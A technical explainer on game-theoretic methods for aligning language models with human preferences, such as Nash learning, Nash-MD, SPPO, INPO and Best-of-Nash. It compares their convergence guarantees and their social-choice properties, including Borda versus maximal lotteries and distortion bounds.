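This caution can be a drawback even without a cycle. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. The Nash policy always gives A. But B wins 74% of the time on average against the other two answers, while A wins only 51%, so a reward model trained equally on all pairs would score B highest. B's large lead over C doesn't affect the Nash policy because a strong opponent would never give C.

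The main argument for caution is that choosing any less demanding opponent requires a justification. Cai and colleagues note that IPO, which trains against a fixed opponent, does not guarantee good results against stronger ones. If the data came from a weak model, B's lead over C may matter little once no competing model gives C. The objection to this caution is strongest where people will compare the model with a known alternative, such as the version it will replace.

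### A leader and a follower

In a Stackelberg game, the players move in turn. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train a leader that answers the prompt and a follower that sees this answer and tries to improve on it. The leader's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the follower's. With KL penalties for both players, the solution is unique. Without penalties, there is always a solution in which neither player randomises, because the follower sees the leader's actual answer, so randomising gives the leader no advantage.

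Take three groups that rank all the answers. Group 1, with 40% of people, ranks A over B over C. Group 2, with 35%, ranks B over C over A, and group 3, with 25%, ranks C over A over B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Without penalties, the methods choose as follows:

| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on all pairs equally | Always B |
| Nash policy | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |
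| Leader | Always A |
| Follower | C in reply to A, A in reply to B, B in reply to C |

The leader chooses A because A has the narrowest worst-case loss. A still wins only 40% of the time against the follower, while the Nash policy wins at least 50% of the time against any opponent that cannot see its answer. Stackelberg training therefore assumes an even worse case for the first answer than Nash training does, but it produces a consistent first answer and a model trained to improve it.

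Pásztor and colleagues argue that this helps users who ask for another try. Suppose the three groups are equally large and a user's favourite is A. Independent samples from the Nash policy include A within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70%. A leader's answer followed by repeated improvements reaches A within two tries 67% of the time and always within three. But a Nash policy that never repeated an answer would do as well, so in this example the whole advantage comes from avoiding repeats.

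Their experiments support the follower more strongly than the leader. They trained a single Qwen model with half a billion parameters to play both roles, and on the follower's turn a prompt asks it to improve the previous answer. According to a preference model fitted to human judgements, the leader performed about as well as a model trained by Nash-MD, and the follower's answers beat the leader's 60.5% of the time. When the Nash-MD model was given the same prompt to improve its own answers, the new versions beat the old ones only 49.3% of the time. The follower's ability to improve answers therefore seems to come from training and not from the prompt alone.

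In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the follower had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark scored by GPT-4, compared with 35.0% for the leader. But the follower was less accurate than the leader on instructions that a program can check (61.9% versus 71.7%). Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may be the cause, since the untrained model's accuracy also fell when it played the follower.

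### More than two players

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a single opponent poorly represents varied annotators and mixed sets of earlier models. In their game, n policies answer the same prompt, and each is trained to have its answer chosen over all the others while staying near the reference policy. If we ignore the KL penalty, each policy wins 1/n of the time in the symmetric equilibrium.

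Choosing one answer from a group can reward variety in a way that pairwise comparison does not. Suppose 65% of people prefer A to B. With two players, the equilibrium is for both to always give A. With three players, if two give A, the third wins a third of the time by also giving A, but 35% of the time by giving B. Always giving A is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and B gets some probability.

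However, the training rule that Wu and colleagues derive uses the average of a policy's pairwise win rates against the other players. If that average is the payoff, a symmetric equilibrium is the same as in the two-player game, because all the opponents are identical and beating them on average is the same as beating one of them. Extra opponents can still change how training reaches the equilibrium.

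### Improving an answer step by step

Koriyama and Liang propose a method with no opponent. It starts with an answer from the reference policy and repeatedly replaces it with another, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. The chance of moving from answer x to answer y is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(U(x, y))

where U measures how strongly people prefer y to x. One option is U = (P(y beats x) − 1/2)/β, which makes each step the optimal KL-penalised response to the current answer as an anchor. The resulting sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that each new answer depends only on the one before. After enough steps, the probability of each answer stops changing, and these final probabilities define the trained policy.

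If U is exactly a difference between two scores, the Markov chain, the Nash equilibrium and reward training all give the same policy. If U also has a small cyclic part, the chain and the Nash equilibrium differ from reward training in almost the same way, and in a simulation with 20 possible answers the two nearly coincided. The choice between these methods therefore matters mainly when cycles are strong.

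Koriyama and Liang also show that when either method runs in rounds and cycles are weak, the first round is close to reward training, with each answer scored by its average advantage over the reference policy's answers. The second round adds the main correction for cycles, and later rounds change little. They suggest that when training is expensive, two rounds may provide most of the benefit.

How quickly the chain settles depends on β as well as on the cycles. For a cycle with three majorities of 67% to 33%, their theorem guarantees that each step reduces the distance to the final policy at least sixfold at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the guaranteed reduction is less than 4% per step. The chain may settle faster than that, but with a weak penalty the theorem no longer guarantees that a few steps are enough.

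## How is the equilibrium approximated with a language model?

The formula for the equilibrium policy has that policy on both sides, so developers have to approach the equilibrium over many rounds of training. The obvious method is self-play, in which each round makes the answers that beat the policy's own answers more likely. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can circle the equilibrium without ever reaching it.

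### Why self-play can go round in circles

A rock-paper-scissors player who always switches to the best reply to their own last move plays paper after rock, scissors after paper, and rock after scissors. The player never settles on one move, but over many rounds plays each a third of the time, which matches the equilibrium.

Changing gradually does not solve the problem. A standard gradual rule, called multiplicative weights, is

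π_next(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η w_t(y))

where π_t is the current policy, w_t(y) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from it, and η is the step size. Suppose the policy plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Paper then wins 62.5% of the time, rock 50% and scissors 37.5%. With η = 1, the next policy plays rock 49.8%, paper 28.2% and scissors 22.0%. Paper keeps growing until it is common enough for scissors to profit, and the chase continues.

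A short calculation shows that the policy never gets closer to the equilibrium π*, if KL(π* ‖ π_t) measures the distance. One update changes this distance by

log(average of exp(η w_t(y)) over the policy's answers) − η/2

A policy wins half its comparisons with itself, so the average of η w_t(y) is η/2. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the change is never negative, and the policy spirals slowly outward.

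The average of all past policies converges to the equilibrium if the steps are small enough. But to use that average, a developer would have to save the model from every round and pick one at random for each answer. A hundred copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call storing such mixtures of models impractical. Averaging the models' parameters takes much less storage, but it does not average their probabilities. Much of the research therefore looks for methods with last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

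### Nash-MD: playing against a blend

The KL penalty helps, because it pulls the policy back towards the reference and counteracts the outward spiral. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, uses the reference policy in the opponent as well. Each round has three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference: π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Find each answer's chance of beating an answer drawn from the blend.
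3. Update from the blend: π_next(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η P(y beats π_mix)).

The blend is a geometric mixture, which takes a weighted average of log-probabilities. If the current policy makes A nine times as likely as B, the reference makes them equally likely and ηβ is 0.25, the blend makes A 9^0.75, or about 5.2, times as likely as B. Ordinary self-play with a KL penalty also updates from this blend, but its opponent is the current policy rather than the blend.

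Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_next) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

Each round removes a fraction ηβ of the distance to the equilibrium and adds an error of at most 2η². With a constant step size, the bound therefore stops improving at 2η/β. If the step in round t is 2/(β(t + 2)), the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. This O(1/T) rate applies to the last policy. As the steps shrink, the reference's weight in the blend also falls, reaching 10% by round 18.

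The guaranteed convergence is slow when the penalty is weak. The bound falls to 0.1 after about 80 rounds at β = 1 and about 8,000 at β = 0.1, though actual convergence may be faster.

How much the blended opponent helps also depends on β. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, ordinary self-play converges only if η is below about 2.1. Nash-MD converges at any η up to 10, the value at which the blend equals the reference policy. At β = 0.01 the advantage almost disappears, and both methods spiral outward once η exceeds about 0.24.

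Munos and colleagues also point out that the speed guaranteed for their method does not depend on the probability of the reference policy's rarest answer, while the speed guaranteed for a version of ordinary self-play does. This is a substantial advantage for a language model, which can write an enormous number of very unlikely texts. Both results assume that the win rates are exact and that training can adjust the probability of every answer separately.

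To train a neural network, they replace the exact update with reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer y, the opponent writes y′, and the update raises or lowers the log-probability of y in proportion to

P(y beats y′ | x) − 1/2 − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

If β is 0.1 and y has a 70% chance of winning and is already 2.7 times as likely as it is under the reference, this comes to 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1. Subtracting 1/2 makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

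In this version, the developers fix α, the reference's weight in the opponent. At α = 0 the method is self-play, and at α = 1 the opponent is always the reference. Nobody can compute a geometric mixture over all full answers, so in practice the method blends the two models' probabilities one token at a time, as *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out.

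On a summarisation task, the policy trained with α = 0.125 beat the self-play policy in 59% of comparisons and the policy trained only against the reference in 84%. The policy trained with α = 0.25 beat the self-play policy in only 50.4%. The case against training only against the reference is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular blend. Munos and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method and present the experiments as an illustration.

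"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" also tests an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters. This approximates playing against the average of past policies and takes little computation.

### One player is enough

Swamy and colleagues prove that one model is enough to train on the two-player game. Training two would double the memory and can be unstable. Because the game is symmetric, two players that start with the same policy and learning rule receive the same feedback and make the same first update. The same argument applies to each later round, so the players remain identical and the second copy can be left out.

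The policy learns by playing against itself, and each answer is rewarded by its chance of beating the policy's other answers. The learning rule must have "no regret", meaning that over many rounds the policy's average win rate approaches that of the best single policy it could have used throughout. Because the policy plays itself, it wins exactly half the time in every round, so no single policy can average much more than half against the policies from all the rounds. That average is the same as the single policy's win rate against the average of those policies, so the average policy is close to the equilibrium.

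For standard learning rules, the duality gap of the average policy after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. It shrinks at nearly 1/T if one policy beats all the others by a clear margin that is at least as large as any margin among the others, so in that case a method that allows for cycles needs few extra rounds.

Developers already use this reward, the within-group win rate, with GRPO, although Swamy and colleagues do not discuss that algorithm. GRPO with this reward is therefore an approximate form of self-play in the preference game.

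The approximation is weakest at equilibria that mix several answers, which are the ones that matter most when preferences form cycles. At such an equilibrium, each of these answers wins half its comparisons in the long run, so differences in win rate within a group of sampled answers are noise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which amplifies this noise to the size of a normal training signal and keeps changing the policy. Leaving out the division would reduce this problem, but the theory would still apply to the average of the policies, and developers normally keep the last one.

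Swamy and colleagues tested their method, SPO, on simple choices and simulated robots, not on language models. They compared it with a reward model that they updated on new comparisons throughout training.

| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Three groups whose combined preferences form a cycle over three options | SPO learned the equilibrium mix almost exactly, while the reward model usually led to a single option |
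| The attempt with the higher true reward always wins | SPO needed about as many samples as the reward model, or fewer |
| The same, with some choices flipped at random | SPO did as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others |
| Score highly, but stay under a limit in the last quarter of each attempt | SPO learned to do this consistently, while the reward model often struggled |

The third row shows an advantage of reward models. Fitting one averages out errors across many comparisons, whereas SPO used each noisy choice directly. Fitting a pairwise preference model might have the same benefit, but the SPO paper leaves that for later work.

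Another experiment shows the circling directly. A four-legged robot moved on a plane, and each finishing position lost to any position in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it. The equilibrium is to finish equally often in every direction. During training, the direction in which the robot finished went round in full circles, so it matched the equilibrium on average, but any single checkpoint would have favoured one direction. The practical version of SPO nevertheless returns only the checkpoint that does best on validation data.

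### Turning each round into a regression

Because reinforcement learning is hard to run stably on large models, several groups looked for simpler updates. In self-play, the multiplicative-weights formula specifies the next policy, so developers can fit the model to that policy, as DPO does with its own target. The obstacle is again the normalising constant, which was Z(x) in the derivation of DPO.

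SPPO, from Wu and colleagues, replaces the logarithm of this constant with η/2. Each answer then has its own target:

loss = (log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − η(w_t(y) − 1/2))²

With η = 1, an answer that wins 80% of the time should become 35% more likely, and one that wins 20% should become 26% less likely. The true logarithm lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8, so the replacement is accurate for small steps but can be far off for large ones. Because the loss determines each answer's probability, the model cannot satisfy it by lowering the probability of an answer that wins more than half the time. This avoids the likelihood displacement seen with DPO.

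In practice, SPPO estimates w_t by comparing several sampled answers with PairRM, a small pairwise model. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the resulting targets ignore how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning, and adjusts them to account for this similarity.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, DNO, that fits the difference between two answers, so the normalising constant cancels. Its loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with the current policy as the reference and a soft label in place of a definite choice. The label is σ(w_t(y₁) − w_t(y₂)), where w_t(y) is the rate at which answer y beats the current policy. If the two answers beat it 80% and 30% of the time, the label is σ(0.5), or 62%.

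Online IPO draws both answers from the current policy and applies the IPO loss to the recorded choice, so it needs no estimate of win rates. IPO's best policy has the same formula as the regularised equilibrium, but with a fixed opponent. If that policy is also the opponent, it is the equilibrium. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* and show that online IPO's average gradient equals that of self-play. The paper's other method, IPO-MD, draws the answers from Nash-MD's blend instead.

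How far developers train the policy before drawing new answers strongly affects whether it settles. If they minimise the IPO loss fully in each round, the policy jumps to the best reply to its previous version, subject to the KL penalty. In rock-paper-scissors with an even reference policy, these jumps settle only if β is above about 0.29. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that such greedy updates are unstable.

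Their method, INPO, limits the jump by changing what the loss measures. IPO's h measures how far the log-probability gap has widened from the reference. INPO measures it from the blend π_mix instead, and aims for a smaller value:

loss = (h_mix(y_w, y_l) − η/2)²

When ηβ = 1, the blend is the reference policy and the loss is exactly the IPO loss. Smaller steps keep the new policy near both the current policy and the reference. As with IPO, one choice per pair of answers is enough, provided both answers are sampled independently from the current policy.

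| Method | Opponent | Loss | Guarantee, if each round is solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | Current policy | Squared error on pairs: h should be 1/(2β) | The minimiser is the regularised equilibrium |
| SPPO | Current policy | Squared error on single answers: the change in log-probability should be η(w_t − 1/2) | The average policy converges |
| DNO | Current policy | DPO-like, with labels from differences in win rate | The average policy converges, and no policy loses to the next by less than half |
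| INPO | Current policy | Squared error on pairs: h_mix should be η/2 | The average policy converges, and so does the last one, at O(1/T) |

DNO guarantees steady improvement only in the sense that each new policy wins at least half its comparisons with the one before. A policy can meet this condition without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats their previous choice every time but ends up where they started.

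INPO's result for the last policy requires a limit on how far any answer's log-probability can move from the reference. SPPO and DNO lack a continuing pull towards the original model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes SPPO as a version of Nash learning in which the policy serves as its own reference. Each round then limits how far the policy moves from the previous one, but over many rounds it can still move far from the original model.

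### Getting the last policy there faster

Optimistic multiplicative weights reduces the circling by replacing w_t in the update with 2w_t − w_(t−1), which predicts the next win rates by extending their latest change. If paper's win rate has begun to fall, the policy shifts away from paper sooner.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that, after an initial period, the distance between the latest policy and the equilibrium shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. Their result needs no KL penalty, so the policy converges to the equilibrium of the original game. In a rock-paper-scissors example where the starting policy almost always plays rock, progress oscillates at first and then becomes steady.

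The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. This is reasonable for rock-paper-scissors but not for a language model, because an answer that loses to every other answer, such as gibberish, has zero probability in every equilibrium. The guaranteed speed also falls with the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With a thousand answers, that probability is at most one in a thousand. Chen and colleagues cite a result that methods of this kind can be arbitrarily slow even with two options.

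Extragradient methods look ahead in another way. They take a trial step, measure the win rates there, then return to the starting point and use those measurements for the real step. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the extragradient method EGPO needs about ten times as many steps to shrink the duality gap tenfold, while MPO, an earlier method whose last policy also converges, needs about a hundred times as many. EGPO and the optimistic method also need only one gradient step per update, whereas SPPO and INPO define each new policy as the solution of a whole training problem, which developers can solve only approximately.

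### Finding answers the policy rarely writes

These convergence results mostly assume that the win rates are known. In training, the judge compares only answers that the policy generates, so if the policy almost never generates the best answer, there may be too few comparisons to show that this answer wins.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/β. At β = 0.01, the paper's bound gives at least a 90% chance that the policy is still far from equilibrium after 1.8 billion samples, but at β = 0.1 the bound is too weak to matter in practice.

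The proposed remedy, ENPO, trains a second policy as an explorer. The explorer looks for answers on which the data so far still allow the largest difference between the current policy and some alternative. Training compares the current policy's answers with the explorer's, and an added term keeps the current policy close to its own recent answers. This removes the exponential growth, although the theoretical version needs larger batches in every round. DENPO, a version for language models that needs less compute, approximates the search for an explorer.

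In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, INPO fell below the starting model when the steps were eight times larger and the KL penalty four times weaker, while DENPO improved. But INPO worked well at its default settings, with β at 0.0025, where the worst-case bound would be extremely large. Good answers are evidently less rare in ordinary chat than in the worst case. The preferences came from a scalar reward model, whose scores cannot form a cycle, so the experiments test exploration and stability but not the handling of cyclic preferences.

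### What the practical versions leave out

The practical version of DNO differs considerably from the algorithm with the theoretical guarantee. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 both to judge answers and to supply some of them. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version from its description and listed the differences in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*.

In each round, the model writes five answers to a prompt, GPT-4o writes a sixth, and GPT-4o rates all six from 0 to 6. Each answer rated at least 5 is treated as a winner and paired with answers rated at least two points lower. A one-point gap is enough when the model's own answer beats GPT-4o's. The model then trains on these pairs, along with some from earlier rounds, using the ordinary DPO loss.

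Because ratings replace the win rates, the pairs for one prompt cannot form a cycle, and cycles are the main reason for playing the game. In the original theory, the soft label never exceeds 73%, even for the largest possible difference in win rates, and a gap on a six-point scale is not a calibrated difference in win rates. Both facts weaken the argument that a wide margin justifies treating each winner as certain to win. Rosset and colleagues rescale the rewards to avoid the 73% limit. Tsai and colleagues did not test this argument, but changing the minimum margin from one to five points moved their results by at most 2.4 percentage points.

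GPT-4o's answers do not come from the policy. Without them, the model lost about seven of the twelve points it had gained over its starting version on a chat benchmark. These were single runs with GPT-4o as the judge, but they suggest that much of the improvement came from learning from a stronger model. Finally, the guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, which Tsai and colleagues never evaluated. They conclude that the guarantees do not apply to the practical version, and describe it as iterative DPO with a different way of building pairs.

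SPPO's theory also covers an average of policies, while in practice it uses a single model. INPO's practice is closer to its theory, because its theorem covers the last policy and its loss uses actual choices between pairs of the policy's own answers. But a higher benchmark score does not show that any of these models is near an equilibrium.

### Solving the game over a few answers

With a small enough set of answers, a computer can solve the game exactly. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, do this when the model is in use, without changing its parameters. Their method, Best-of-Nash, samples N answers to a prompt and asks a pairwise preference model to compare every pair. It then finds the probabilities π(y₁), …, π(y_N) that solve

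maximise v, subject to: Σⱼ π(yⱼ) P(yⱼ beats yᵢ) ≥ v for every answer yᵢ

Here v is the mix's lowest win rate against any of the sampled answers. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem. The system then draws its reply using the probabilities in the solution.

The solution is exact for the sampled answers and the preference model's predictions about them, but the sample may be unrepresentative and the predictions may be wrong. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the true duality gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C equals 1 divided by the probability of the base model's rarest answer. With ten equally likely answers and a typical error of one percentage point, the gap is at most 0.3, so no rival wins more than 65% of comparisons. The theorem requires 212 samples in this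 case.

They also show that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Suppose the preference model has A narrowly beating B, but its error is large enough that B might really beat A. No calculation can determine which answer is really better, so the safest choice is to give each one half the time. The bound depends on the probability of the rarest answer, which is so small for a real language model that the bound guarantees nothing. In experiments, however, the method with 64 samples brought an untuned model's summaries to about the quality of those from a version trained with DPO.

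Linear programming becomes slow as N grows, so Hosseini and colleagues also offer a version that uses repeated self-play with optimistic updates and returns the average of the policies from all rounds. Past policies are easy to store here because each is a list of N probabilities.

Most of the computation goes into the comparisons. Sixty-four answers make 2,016 pairs, and the system has to judge that many for every new prompt, whereas a trained policy needs comparisons only during training. The method also can't return an answer that the base model didn't write. If a good answer turns up once in ten thousand samples, 64 samples will miss it more than 99% of the time.

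## When people disagree, which answer does each method pick?

The methods can pick different answers from the same votes, even when majority preferences form no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a favourite colour. Each colour stands for a possible answer to a prompt. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue therefore beats both red and green by 60% to 40%, and all five people prefer red to green.

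### Red or blue?

If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green, so reward training favours red. These scores imply that red beats blue 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. They have to account for red's perfect record against green as well as its narrow loss to blue, and no single scale can do both. (The scores stay finite because green sometimes beats blue and blue sometimes beats red.)

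With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each colour a third of the time, the methods settle at these probabilities:

| Method | Red | Blue | Green | With no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, or DPO at its optimum | 95% | 5% | 0% | Always red |
| IPO, with the reference policy as opponent | 65% | 33% | 2% | Always red |
| Nash policy | 31% | 64% | 5% | Always blue |

The first two rows differ less than they appear to, because β is on a different scale for scores than for win rates. At β = 0.4, reward training gives red 67% of the time and blue 31%, nearly the same as the IPO result.

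With these comparisons, reward training and IPO don't favour blue at any value of β. But the Nash policy favours red if β is above about 0.43. A penalty that strong keeps more than a fifth of the probability on green, and red then gains more from beating green than it loses to blue.

### Why reward training picks red

Red has the highest Borda score. In a Borda election with three candidates, each ballot gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A colour's score is also the number of pairwise comparisons it wins. Each colour is compared with two others on each of the five ballots, so red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons.

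*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by Borda score if labelers compare all pairs equally often. This follows from the earlier result that the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate, because a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to Zermelo.

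IPO maximises the average win rate directly, so without a KL penalty it picks the same answer as reward training and DPO (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, *Distortion of AI Alignment*, 2025).

Borda elections are open to tactical voting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three blue voters claimed to prefer green to red, red would fall to 5 points and blue would win with 6. The two red voters can't change the Nash policy in this example by misreporting, because the three blue voters are enough to give blue a majority over both red and green.

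### The answers nobody wants can decide the winner

As explained earlier, fitted scores depend on the choice of pairs. If labelers compare red with blue more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, blue's score overtakes red's. At four times as often, blue leads by 0.19, and reward training at β = 0.1 gives blue 86% of the time. The Nash policy stays the same, because it uses only the win rate within each pair. (Rarely compared pairs will still have noisier estimates.)

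When developers draw both answers in each pair independently from one policy, red scores higher than blue if green makes up more than a fifth of the answers, and lower if it makes up less. So the winner may change if a developer gathers new comparisons as the policy improves. After one round of reward training at β = 0.1, the policy almost never writes green, so a reward model fitted only to comparisons of the policy's new answers would put blue first.

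Paraphrases matter for the same reason. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model tends to produce the same answer in many wordings, and that the number of wordings in a sample reflects the sampling process as much as anyone's preferences. Suppose a pool contains two wordings of red, two of blue and one of green, and people are indifferent between wordings of the same answer. Red and blue tie. If sampling produces a second wording of green, red wins. Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones. Adding clones does not affect maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind the Nash policy.

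According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce several people's judgements of a pair to the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This data-cleaning step can also change the winner. With enough people per pair, the scores then rank answers by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. Blue wins two, red one and green none, so reward training would now pick blue.

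The result depends on how many people judge each pair. Blue overtakes red once a majority of the labelers prefers blue to red more than two-thirds of the time. With three randomly chosen labelers the figure is about 65%, so red keeps its lead. With five it is 68%, so blue moves ahead.

### Why the Nash policy picks blue

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the Nash policy without a KL penalty is a maximal lottery when an indifferent person counts as half a vote for each answer. Ordinary comparison data already meet this condition if indifferent labelers choose at random.

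Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats every alternative. A method is Condorcet consistent if it always picks the Condorcet winner when one exists. The unpenalised Nash policy is Condorcet consistent, but the example shows that reward training is not.

There may be no answer that a majority prefers to every other answer a language model could write. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore also consider the Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside it. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, the set might contain many good summaries, with no agreement about which is best. A Smith-consistent method gives only answers from this set. In the earlier example from Swamy and colleagues, the Smith set was the cycle of three options, and the Nash policy never gave the fourth.

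Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much depends on using the win rate itself as the payoff. They replace a win rate t with a payoff Ψ(t), where Ψ can be almost any function, and assume that no two answers tie exactly. The game is Condorcet consistent if and only if

- Ψ(t) is less than Ψ(1/2) whenever t is below 1/2, and
- Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) whenever t is above 1/2.

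If the payoff Ψ is continuous at 1/2, Smith consistency also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), which makes the game symmetric between the two players.

Log-odds meet all these conditions, so a game played for log-odds would also pick blue. Reward training counts wins in log-odds too, but it picks red, as does IPO, which counts plain win rates. The methods differ in this example because of the opponent each answer is compared against. Reward training and IPO average over a fixed mix of answers that includes green, while the opponent in the game can stop choosing green.

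The conditions also indicate which errors in a preference model matter. If 60% of people prefer blue to red but the model predicts 95%, the unpenalised Nash policy still gives blue, whereas a prediction of 49% would change the policy. The additional condition for Smith consistency fails if the model's predictions for the two orders of a pair don't add up to 100%. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee a total of 100%. Averaging the predictions for both orders would restore that total.

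A better-known argument for maximal lotteries comes from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no deterministic voting rule for three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries come from the only rule that satisfies a version of these conditions for random choices. One condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the choice between red and blue must not depend on how people rank green. (Some researchers say that RLHF does satisfy "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but they mean a different property with the same name, concerning the ratio between two options' shares of the vote.)

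Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the predictions on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons and a prompt asking for its favourite colour. After training with a reward model and PPO, Gemma answered red almost every time, while after self-play with the SPO algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, it answered blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, PPO training produced blue instead of red, and self-play still produced blue.

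This confirms the theory in a very simple setting. The answers were single words, and the self-play run used win rates taken directly from the dataset, with no learned preference model and no KL penalty. A tenth of each training batch was also an even sample of the three colours, so every colour appeared in training even if the policy rarely produced it.

### The case for red

Always giving red gets everyone their first or second choice, while always giving blue leaves two people in five with their last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and note the standard criticism that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Favouring compromise may be reasonable for a general-purpose assistant, provided its developers know they have chosen to do so.

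There is also the objection that majorities ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose each person has a utility for each colour, from 0 for worthless to 1 for ideal. The two red voters value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. These are two possibilities for the three blue voters:

| | Blue voters' utility for red | Average utility of red | Average utility of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is nearly as good as blue | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
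| Red is nearly worthless | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The ballots are identical in both cases, so no voting rule can determine which colour would satisfy people more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to rank answers by average utility.

The objection therefore counts against majority rule but doesn't fully support Borda. Borda uses ranks as a rough measure of strength of feeling, and the ranks depend on which other options are included. With only two options, Borda is the same as majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The information bothers them very little and could matter enormously to the rest, but reward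 training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. If the only choice is whether to mention the grant, the Nash policy leaves it out too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe cases in which the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility, but the fitted scores rank the answers differently. They caution that giving more weight to strong feelings can mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences.

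Comparisons can still reflect how strongly people feel if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose each person's choices follow Bradley–Terry, and someone with a utility gap of 1 between two answers picks the one they prefer 99% of the time. In the first row of the table, the blue voters then pick blue over red only 61% of the time. Overall, red wins 63% of comparisons with blue, and the Nash policy always gives red. In the second row, the Nash policy still gives blue. Majority-vote labels discard much of this information about strength of feeling, and a judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair never provides it.

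### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz and colleagues build their analysis on the same assumption about inconsistency. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and

P(user picks y₁ over y₂) = σ(k × (u(y₁) − u(y₂)))

where k is the steepness, which they call β. At k = 4.6, a user picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time.

They then define a method's distortion. For any population, it compares the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach with the average utility of the policy that the method produces. Distortion is the worst such ratio over all populations, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1. Many of the results involve the quantity

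D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.34 at k = 4.6 and close to k/2 when k is large. With unlimited comparisons, the bounds are:

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion when the policy must stay near the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, if each user judges one pair | At least D | At least D |
| Nash policy | D | D |
| Reward model or DPO | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with k |

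At k = 4.6, the Nash policy is therefore guaranteed at least 43% of the best possible average utility, compared with 18% for a reward model with no KL limit. As k grows, a reward model's worst case becomes at least about twice as bad as the Nash policy's.

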